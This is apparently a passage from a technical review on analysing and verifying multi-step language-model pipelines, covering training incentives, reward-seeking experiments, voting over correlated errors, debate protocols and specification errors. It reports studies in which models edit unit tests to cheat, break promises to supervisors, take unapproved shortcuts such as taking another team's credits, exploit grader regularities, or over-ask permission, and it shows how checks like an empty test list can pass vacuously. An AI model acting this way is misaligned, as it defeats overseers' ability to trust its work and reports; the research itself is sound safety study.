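Here $z$ is the level of the trait in a reply, and $w$ is proportional to the factor by which training multiplies that reply's probability. If the trait is "weak tests" and $w$ is the chance of passing, the running example gives $0.0875 / 0.775 \approx 0.11$, which is the rise from 50% to 61% calculated earlier.

Now suppose that 70% of weak test sets and 40% of thorough ones use joke names for the tests. The names don't affect the reward, so a causal influence diagram contains no incentive to use them. The share of test sets with joke names still rises from 55% to 58% in one round, and it approaches 70% as weak test sets replace thorough ones. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The absence of an incentive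 in the diagram is therefore a poor guide to whether a trait will spread.

### Two pipelines with the same program

The ordinary pipeline and the MONA pipeline run the same code and start from the same weights. Their calls have the same types, their steps have the same contracts, and a temporal rule permits the same runs of each. Only the training objective differs, and none of those languages can express it. Hyperproperties, which compare several runs, can't separate the pipelines either as long as every reply remains possible, because both then have the same set of traces.

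A probabilistic program also has the same text for both pipelines. After training, the pipelines would have different distributions over tests, and call 1 would meet a contract on coverage at different rates. But measuring this requires training both models, whereas a designer can see the difference between the pipelines in the causal diagram before training.

This advantage disappears at deployment, when neither pipeline rewards its calls. Accurate diagrams of the two pipelines would then be identical, even though one pipeline writes weak tests. To predict the difference, a developer has to know what each model learned in training.

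### Incentives that training didn't supply

A prompt or a task can create an incentive that the model was never trained on. If models generally act like utility maximisers, they should respond to these incentives too.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests this with a game based on the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams, in which one member bears the cost of effort that mainly benefits others. Each agent has a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can either answer an easy question of its own and earn 0.35, or pay a cost $k$ to find the unsafe option in the other agent's case and send a warning.

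In the most controlled version, the partner follows a script, so the team succeeds if the model pays for the information and fails otherwise. If the model receives a share $\alpha$ of the team's reward, which is worth 1 in total, paying for the information changes its own payoff by

$$m = \alpha - 0.35 - k.$$

A model that maximises its payoff should switch when $\alpha$ passes $0.35 + k$. The diagram's arrows are the same on both sides of this boundary, so predicting the switch requires the numbers in a structural causal influence model. Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions per model at nine values of $k$. The table shows the share of decisions in which each of three models paid.

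| Model | Just below the boundary ($m = -0.05$) | At the boundary | Just above ($m = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

These three models switched almost exactly where the payoff changed sign. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 paid more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying lowered its own payoff, although it could always identify the more profitable choice. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

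Opus 4.8's behaviour is harder to explain by incentives than the table suggests. It paid in 46.3% of all decisions where paying was unprofitable, but in only 14.8% of those just below the boundary. It must therefore have paid more often further below the boundary, where paying would lose it more, which is the opposite of what a payoff-maximiser would do.

A fixed disposition to help doesn't explain everything either, because Fable 5 was generous with a scripted partner but uncooperative in the full game, which had none. In the full game, it acquired information 56% of the time when the information was free and only 6% of the time when it cost 0.15. Both agents would have earned more by exchanging warnings at any cost below 0.30.

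Optimising directly for the game's reward had a more predictable effect. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's prompt based on its past scores, and left the weights unchanged. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its purchases of information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. As with the weak tests, optimisation found an easier way to earn the reward than the designer intended. The new prompt exploited a regularity in the game, where the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Removing this regularity cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero.

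*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studies incentives that arise in ordinary office tasks. In one, a cloud service is running out of budget, and the agent can either request an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. Each of the benchmark's seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. Eight variants change conditions such as the stakes or whether the shortcut is forbidden. Ten models each ran every combination of task and variant three times.

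The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. The increase from blocking fits a causal model with numerical values, because the shortcut adds little unless the agent can't finish without it. But the totals imply that agents took the shortcut in at most 28% of the blocked runs.

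The models differed more than a shared diagram can explain. All ten faced the same tasks and consequences, but two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Those cases made up 17% of the two models' runs, compared with 2% for the other eight models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to know why a model took a shortcut, so these cases may just as easily reflect a habit of finishing tasks by any means as a calculation about consequences.

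In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, each agent draws its own diagram, typically with utility nodes for helpfulness and safety, and a description of the diagram goes into the agent's prompt. The main test was RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 cases that ask a coding agent to run or write harmful code. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Prompt | GPT-4o refused | Attack succeeded | Claude refused | Attack succeeded |
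|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.8% | 69.9% | 22.1% | 64.4% |
| Safety instructions | 30.8% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 42.9% |
| Agent's own diagram | 46.9% | 41.8% | 50.7% | 37.5% |

On a separate benchmark of phone tasks, two of the models completed up to 14% fewer harmless tasks with the diagram, mainly because agents asked for permission before reading text messages. The experiment shows that including consequences in a model's prompt can change its behaviour. It doesn't test whether a diagram drawn by someone else would have predicted that behaviour, because the model chose the utilities and then read them in its prompt.

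### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the utility-maximising view. A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs so that what the grader rewards conflicted with what the developer wants.

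They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers behaviour $f$ and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies then show $f$, the gap

$$R_1 - R_2$$

is positive when the model sides with the grader. Teaching the grader's preference alone would not be enough, because a model might infer that the developers want the same thing and follow the grader for their sake.

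Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the work. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
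|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as in the 87% condition, so most of its gap comes from becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. That is still what a reward-seeker would do. A second task, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

The researchers also measured neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader grew during the run, while preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

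Another of their results is closer to the test-then-code pipeline. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train two models that cheated on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. At least the first model seems to have learned something broader than editing tests, so reward-hacking can lead to reward-seeking.

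It is unclear how far this generalises. The o3 checkpoints come from a single training run, and vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. That failure is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their documents work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't have the intended effect.

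Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses those pressures as measurable quantities. Researchers could use these measurements to test whether more diverse training favours reward-seeking, as the toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts.

### An experiment that would settle it

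A researcher could use the test-then-code pipeline to separate the two views directly. They could train a model with ordinary RL until call 1 reliably writes weak tests, then use invented documents to change what copies of the model believe. One copy would learn that the grader rewards thorough tests and that users prefer simple ones, and another would learn the reverse.

If the model is pursuing reward, the first copy should start writing thorough tests while the second keeps writing weak ones. If training only gave it a habit, both copies should keep writing weak tests. Repeating the procedure with a model trained with MONA would show whether removing an incentive during training also makes a model less sensitive to its grader.

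The experiment would have to cover several model families and check that each copy retains the new belief while it works. It should also vary how much the grader supposedly rewards each kind of test, as Malenfant varied $\alpha$ and $k$. If models switch behaviour where the payoff changes sign, even on tasks unlike those in training, then a diagram with a utility node for the believed grader is a sound basis for predicting what deployed models do. If they don't, incentive analysis applies only to training, and developers will have to measure each trained model's behaviour separately.

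## Do correct steps add up to a correct answer?

Training can shape what each call tends to do, but a pipeline's answer also depends on how the calls' mistakes combine. Factored cognition assumes that calls are *local*, meaning that each one sees only its own prompt, so a developer can check it and count its errors separately from the rest. Languages that describe a pipeline one call at a time, such as types and contracts, rely on the same assumption.

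Suppose a task takes 100 calls, each is right with probability 0.99, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the run succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The run can instead make three calls at every step and take the majority answer. If each call is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, at least two of the three are wrong with probability $3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$, which is about 0.0003 here. The whole run then succeeds 97% of the time.

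Three replies to the same prompt are independent draws from the model's distribution, but that distribution may favour the same wrong answer. Let $s$ be the probability that a step is one the model always gets wrong. Voting can't remove these errors, so a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability at most $(1-s)^n$, however many calls the scaffold makes. In the table, each call is still wrong 1% of the time on average.

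| Share of errors common to every draw | One call per step | Three votes per step | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 37% | 88% | 90% |
| 50% | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% | 37% |

If half of the errors are shared, voting loses most of its benefit, and a developer who measures only the average error rate can't tell which row applies.

### From nested brackets to a million moves

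Early experiments showed that working in steps helps, but that every step has to be correct. EleutherAI, a research group, asked GPT-3 to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, either directly or by writing out each step within one call. In a second task, separate calls split a function into simpler ones and recombined the results.

| Depth | Expression, direct | Expression, in steps | Functions, direct | Functions, separate calls |
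|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Padding the direct prompt with spaces, to give the model as much computation as it had with worked steps, didn't help. If each added level of brackets had been as hard as the first, accuracy would have fallen to 44% and then 29%. It fell further, so the steps were getting harder. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, the model had to work out which calculations to do. It scored 21% to 22% with or without worked steps, and guessing would score 20%.

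Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took decomposition much further. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, received the strategy, the disk positions and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions.

For each move, the scaffold kept sampling until one answer led every other by $k$ votes. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability

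$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a lead of three, all the moves would be right 34% of the time. A lead of four would raise that to 99% and take about one more call per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The model's actual error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough, and the run finished without a mistake.

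MAKER also discarded every reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. With a more forgiving parser, which repaired the format and kept long replies, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. A reply that fails a type check may therefore also contain bad reasoning, and repairing its format removes that sign of it. Even with the strict parser, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

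### When the vote converges on the wrong move

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried voting over isolated moves on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. For $n = 12$ that is 168 moves, far fewer than in the Hanoi run. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but from $n = 12$ upward it got a few "hard steps" wrong more than half the time.

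Voting makes an error more likely on such a step. If one call is right 40% of the time and all wrong replies agree, the formula above gives the right move a 23% chance of winning with a lead of three and 2% with a lead of ten. A run of 100 moves can contain such a step and still average 99% accuracy if the other 99 moves are right 99.6% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives the calls more context. It samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the replies agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and LEAD votes over what these sequences imply for the current move. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle up to $n = 13$, while isolated steps failed beyond $n = 11$.

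The remedy works by making the steps less local, but it still misses the most consistent errors. At $n = 13$, LEAD takes 13 samples. If the model makes the same wrong move 95% of the time, all 13 samples would agree on that move in about half of all attempts, and LEAD would accept it.

### Different models, same mistakes

The hard steps differed greatly between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models. Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging.

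Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

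The choice of models that vote also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the models' errors were independent, the majority would be correct on 95% of questions even if each model were right only 70% of the time. But when these models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

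Results in forecasting are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By Nicolini's approximation, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The corresponding correlation for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from an earlier study, so the size of the difference between models and people is uncertain.

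Using a second model as a judge has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A contract that relies on one model to check another's work therefore needs an error rate measured for that pair.

### Agents that keep going after a mistake

In the puzzles, one wrong move is final, but agents can read an error message and try again, so a wrong step doesn't always make the result wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents doing software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%.

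Errors were also far from independent. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. This may be partly because every step is more likely to fail on a difficult task, but either way, the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. If 10% of steps are wrong, 12% of 20-step runs would contain no mistakes if errors were independent, compared with about 38% if a wrong step made the next one 12 times as likely to be wrong.

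Because agents can recover from mistakes, multiplying average accuracies can underestimate how often they succeed, just as it can overestimate the benefit of voting. Recovery depended mainly on the task and on feedback from the environment. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them, while computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck.

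### Which problems have small parts?

MAKER's prompts contained the strategy for solving the puzzle. A deeper objection to factored cognition is that finding the steps is often most of the work and doesn't split into small independent tasks.

An engineer who wants to know why a website is slow might ask which database query takes longest and learn from the answer that the database isn't the problem. Each answer changes which question is worth asking next. One person can go through thousands of such rounds in a month, but a call in a recipe has time for only a few. If every answer increased understanding by 10%, ten rounds would multiply it by 2.6 and a hundred rounds by almost 14,000.

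A recipe could use another call to choose the next question, but choosing it well may be as hard as solving the original problem. Passing information as text also limits what the calls can share. A sub-call that isn't given the wider problem may leave out a finding that would have mattered elsewhere.

Correct sub-answers don't guarantee a correct final answer. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Press and colleagues that a model got about 40% of questions wrong even when it had answered every sub-question correctly. Having the model ask and answer explicit follow-up questions reduced that share.

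Ought's practical reply to these objections is to improve the decomposition between runs. Reppert and colleagues started with a crude recipe, compared its answers with known correct ones, used the trace to find the step that failed, and then split or rewrote that step. On questions that they had held back for testing, accuracy rose on all three tasks:

| Task | Simple baseline | Refined recipe |
|---|---|---|
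| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assess whether participants followed the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

This is good evidence that a recurring task can be factored once someone has studied it. It's weak evidence about new problems. The objection is that a recipe can't alternate between questions and answers, and here the developers did that themselves, with access to the right answers. Many of the gains also came from helping a 2022-era model handle long documents.

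Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether most problems can be usefully decomposed. Every computation a model performs already breaks down into operations on a chip, and they hope that most problems have a useful decomposition somewhere between that level and the whole problem. In preliminary tests, they also used model calls to propose and vote on ways to split up large multiplications, with promising results. But multiplication has a well-known method, so these tests don't show whether the approach works for problems without one.

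### Debate checks one path

Debate separates finding an answer from checking it. A capable model can solve the problem by any method, then break its *argument* into parts for a judge. The objection about choosing good questions is much weaker here, because the debaters choose the parts after finding the answer.

Debate is simple to write as a recipe. Stuhlmüller and colleagues use a loop in which two agents alternate for eight turns, and they leave adding a judge as an exercise. The theory of debate concerns what the judge must check. If every claim rests on five subclaims and the argument is four levels deep, it ends in 625 basic claims, but the debaters' choices lead the judge down a single path to one of them.

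Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove how little the judge needs. Take any yes-or-no question that a procedure can settle in $T$ steps, some of which ask for human judgement in prompts of length $l$. There is then a debate with these properties:

- The honest debater needs time of order $T \log T$, and always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.
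- The judge needs time of order $l \log T$.
- The number of human judgements is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$.

In the protocol, debater A writes out the whole procedure, debater B names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by redoing the work. The theorem also allows *cross-examination*, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's replies.

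For the Hanoi solution, A would list the 1,048,575 moves and B would point to a bad one. In a variant without cross-examination, A states the position at the halfway point and B chooses which half to dispute. About 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single move.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge reads when all-powerful debaters argue about a logic circuit. For a circuit with $m$ gates, $\log_2 m + 3$ bits are enough: the number of the disputed gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

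In the test-then-code pipeline, one debater could defend the code $C$ while the other looks for an input on which it fails. The judge would then only have to work out the right output for that input. Weak tests from call 1 would matter less, since a debater defending a wrong program that passes them can still lose.

The judge's errors no longer build up over 100 steps, but they don't vanish. A judge who is right about 99% of steps may be right in fewer than 99% of debates, because a dishonest debater can steer towards the steps that the judge gets wrong. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can tolerate such errors.

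### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The honest debater has to predict human judgement accurately, and the argument must be short enough to write out in full, in steps that people could check. As with LLMExec, the proof doesn't show that real models meet its assumptions.

Because human judgement is partly random, the procedure must also be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that changing the probability of each judgement by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$. The judge then needs a number of human judgements proportional to $K^2$, and the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5.

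The opening example is close to the worst case. If all 100 steps must be right, a small change in each step's accuracy near 99% changes the probability of a correct answer by about 37 times as much, so $K$ is at least 37. The method saves work only when $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$, which is 10 here.

A constant can also be large. For $K = 1$, the printed protocol requires almost 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked this theorem in Lean with different constants, which they advise readers to trust over the printed ones. In either version, the theorem describes how resource requirements grow and isn't a practical estimate of them.

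*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead pursues efficient proofs by a single prover for computations that consult an outside source of judgement. Such proofs would remove the need for an opponent.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Requiring debaters to write out every step removes much of the appeal of debate, because they can no longer expand only the disputed part of a huge argument. But if they can leave steps out, a dishonest debater can use an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

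The standard example uses a large number $x$ that is the product of two secret primes. Debater A claims that $x$ is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. B can tell from a quick test that $x$ isn't prime. But to win, B has to point to a range that contains a factor, and no known method can find one efficiently for numbers of this kind. B can only guess, and each further division makes it less likely that all of B's guesses are right.

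Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what B must do. B no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate probabilities:

1. The prover, A, makes a claim, and the estimator, B, gives the probability that it is true.
2. A breaks the claim into subclaims, and B gives probabilities for those.
3. A earns reward by predicting whether B's earlier estimate was too high or too low compared with what the new ones imply.
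4. A picks one subclaim, and the process repeats until human judgement settles a basic claim.

In the prime number example, B can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. Whichever range A picks probably contains none. B's estimate is then off by only 10 percentage points, and by about one point after the next division, so A can't earn much from these errors.

The same approach suits code with a bug that nobody can find. In the running example, 63% of the programs that pass weak tests solve the task, so B can answer "63%" without finding a failing input. A can't gain by disputing that figure unless it can tell which programs are wrong.

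### The price of stability

Honest provers need a further condition, *$\rho$-stability*. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(\text{conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

For an argument of depth $d$, an honest prover that has a stable decomposition and can answer every subclaim earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. A prover that is often wrong earns less than this against a suitable estimator. Under these conditions, if training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first, the prover answers almost every question correctly.

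A conclusion supported by two thirds of a large set of studies is stable, with $\rho = 4$, because a few bad studies can't overturn it. A chain that needs all of its $q$ parts has $\rho = q$. If we check a million-step proof by repeated halving, then $\rho = 2$ and $d = 20$, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth. A reward that small would hardly affect training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

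Even those claims can require a very large estimator. The bound on its size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. This factor is already about a billion for ten subclaims, yet stability usually comes from having many pieces of evidence. The protocol errs on the side of caution by rejecting unstable arguments, even correct ones. Its guarantee is about average rewards, so individual debates can still end in a wrong verdict.

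An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected it by redefining stability using each sub-answer's overall probability instead of its conditional probability.

The proof that a suitable estimator exists uses a procedure that nobody can run because it requires the true answers. Whether training would find one is an empirical question. A misconception shared by both debaters is a particular risk, because the estimator would then give a false claim a high probability, which the prover would not dispute.

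Models also struggle to find ordinary mistakes, as the 2023 protocol requires B to do. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to identify the first mistake in long agent runs, and the best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model, trained on labelled mistakes, did better. When it chose among an agent's attempts at tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Training can therefore improve a model's ability to locate errors, though no opponent was trying to hide the errors in these experiments.

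## Does the formal text say what its author meant?

Proofs, monitors and contracts check a pipeline against a statement that somebody wrote. If that statement is wrong, a pipeline can pass the check and still not do what the author intended. Errors can enter when an author translates an intention into a formula, when a developer decides which observable events the formula's symbols stand for, or when the pipeline that runs differs from the one the formula describes.

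### From a wish to a formula

Suppose a developer wants the test-then-code pipeline to return only code that has passed its tests. With the past-time operators introduced earlier, two formulas look like reasonable translations:

$$G(return \to O\,pass) \qquad\qquad G(return \to (\neg code)\ S\ pass)$$

The left formula requires a pass at some earlier point, and the right one also requires that no new code has appeared since. The trace `tests`, `code`, `pass`, `code`, `return` satisfies the left formula but violates the right one. The developer almost certainly wanted the right one, but a monitor that correctly checks the left one would approve this run.

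Most of the evidence on how often language models make such mistakes concerns PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL *domain file* lists the possible actions and their effects. A *problem file* gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. A conventional program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. Their systematic review, which searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies, reports that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct on one benchmark. They rate the certainty of this result "Very Low", their lowest rating, which means further studies are likely to find substantially different figures. Seven of their nine main claims have the same rating.

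The selection of studies is also uncertain because one author did the original screening. When three authors repeated the search in September, they agreed well on which papers to include. But the new search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies and found ten eligible studies the first had missed.

In *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o scored 24.8% with no training for the task, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after fine-tuning. The benchmark covers three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

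Many different files can describe the same problem, so comparing their text would not work. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm compares their meaning instead:

1. Turn each file into a graph that links objects to the facts about them.
2. Add to each goal any fact that must be true whenever the goal is met. If the goal puts every ball in a room, for example, the robot's grippers must be empty.
3. Look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

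A planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's files, so most of the wrong ones described a solvable problem other than the one requested. Many of the errors, though, were type declarations for objects in domains that don't use types. These are mistakes, but not misunderstandings of the task, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations.

Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran three models on about 60 Planetarium problems each and let them revise each file up to twice after automated feedback. The table gives the share of files that were semantically correct.

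| Model | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% |

The range of 24.8% to 34.2% is therefore out of date as a description of what models can do in these domains.

Models also do well on goals that people wrote. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, more than half of them from people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

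These tasks are still easier than specifying a pipeline. Planetarium's descriptions come from templates, so someone has already chosen and stated the relevant facts. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) found that more natural descriptions were harder for the models of the time. Those models also had to write the domain file, whereas the models in the tests by Planetarium and by Balyo and colleagues received a finished one. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the model has to work out the predicates, preconditions and effects itself.

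On problems with durations and quantities, the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference only 7% to 25% of the time. But this comparison was much stricter, because the files had to contain the same facts and optimise the same quantity as the reference, and only object names could differ. When Opus 4.7 wrote files for the Planetarium problems without an example in its prompt, all of them were semantically correct, but only 77% passed the strict comparison. The low match rates therefore don't show how many files for the harder problems were wrong.

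Less is known about temporal logic, which matters more for pipelines. Dantas and colleagues report that over 90% of the formulas from leading models were well formed, but they found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. Most of the studies they reviewed date from 2023 to 2025, so current models may do better.

A better translator can't supply a requirement that the author never stated. NL2Spec, one of the tools in the review, asks the user about ambiguous requirements. For the two formulas above, a tool could show the developer the five-event trace and ask whether that run should be allowed. The answer would determine which formula to use without the developer having to read either one.

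### When "verified" is true of an empty check

A formula can use only the symbols in its vocabulary. Half of Balyo and colleagues' goals were impossible to express with the available predicates and objects, and the right response was to explain why. The models wrote a formula anyway for two to four of these 45 goals. They did so more often before the researchers listed possible reasons for refusing in the prompt. A user who received such a formula might not notice that part of the goal was missing.

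Even when a suitable symbol exists, someone has to decide which events make it true. Consider the rule $G(return \to O\,verified)$ for the test-then-code pipeline, and suppose the scaffold records `verified` whenever this function returns true:

```
def run(C, T):
    return all(passes(C, t) for t in T)
```

If call 1 returns an empty list of tests, Python's `all` returns true, because the list contains no test that the code fails. The trace `tests`, `code`, `verified`, `return` then satisfies the rule, although the scaffold has not run a single test. Stricter definitions of `verified` exclude this run but admit others:

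| `verified` is true when | A run that satisfies it without a useful check |
|---|---|
| Every test passes | The list of tests is empty |
| There is at least one test, and every test passes | The only test checks that the function exists |
| The tests also reject one known wrong program | The tests cover only the input on which that program fails |
| A judge model also approves the tests | The judge is mistaken |

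This happened in the Django bug fix described earlier, where Lean accepted any non-empty string as evidence that the fix worked.

Using a model as the judge moves the problem into the judge's error rate. In Rosa and colleagues' system, a model called the critic decides whether a PDDL problem matches its English description. The researchers checked 24 verdicts of a critic based on GPT-4.1-mini by hand:

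| | Critic accepted | Critic rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the description | 9 | 8 |
| Unfaithful | 3 | 4 |

The critic agreed with the researchers in 13 cases, fewer than the 17 it would have matched by accepting everything. Of the problems it accepted, 75% were faithful, compared with 71% of the whole sample, so its approval was almost no evidence that a problem was faithful. The sample is small, and GPT-4.1-mini is a weak model by current standards.

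A stronger model isn't necessarily a reliable critic of its own work. In one run with GPT-5.5, the critic accepted all 59 completed problems, including the four that were not equivalent to the reference. Four errors are too few to estimate how often the critic misses errors. But if a formula contains the atom "the critic approves", that atom represents the critic's opinion, which can be wrong even when the logic around it is exact.

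### The file and the program that runs

The four lines of the test-then-code pipeline guarantee that it never returns code without first running it against the tests. If a function elsewhere catches a timeout from the test runner and returns the code anyway, the whole system no longer guarantees this, even though the four lines haven't changed.

Liu measured how much of an agent such a partial description can leave out, using 835 public agent configurations. A checker translated each configuration file into a term of $\lambda_A$ and tested it for missing parts. It found at least one error in 786 files (94.1%), which Liu calls *structurally incomplete*. The most common errors were a missing `terminate` tool (483 files), a missing system prompt (282) and no named model (51).

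An incomplete file isn't necessarily faulty, because the missing part may be somewhere else. CrewAI, the framework used for 53% of the files, defines its tools in Python code, so its configuration files are incomplete by design. Of the 483 agents without a `terminate` tool, the framework itself stopped 300, and another 95 had a limit on the number of rounds. The other 88 had no visible way to stop.

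Liu then took 50 errors from frameworks other than CrewAI and searched the surrounding code and settings for the missing part. It was present elsewhere in 23 cases and absent in 27, so the checker's *precision*, the share of its reported errors that were genuine, was 54% (95% confidence interval 40% to 67%). For missing system prompts, precision was only 39%, because many developers write their prompts in Python.

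When the checker also read the Python code, its precision on the same 50 cases rose to 96%. On a larger sample of 175, precision rose from 51% to 100%. For the CrewAI files in that sample, Liu used general knowledge of the framework to judge which errors were genuine, without inspecting each project. Even a genuine error means only that a part was missing, and Liu did not run the agents to see whether they failed.

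Liu also proves that every error-level finding marks a real defect in the meaning of the configuration. The 23 false alarms don't contradict this theorem, because it applies only to the term built from the file, while the running agent also includes the Python code.

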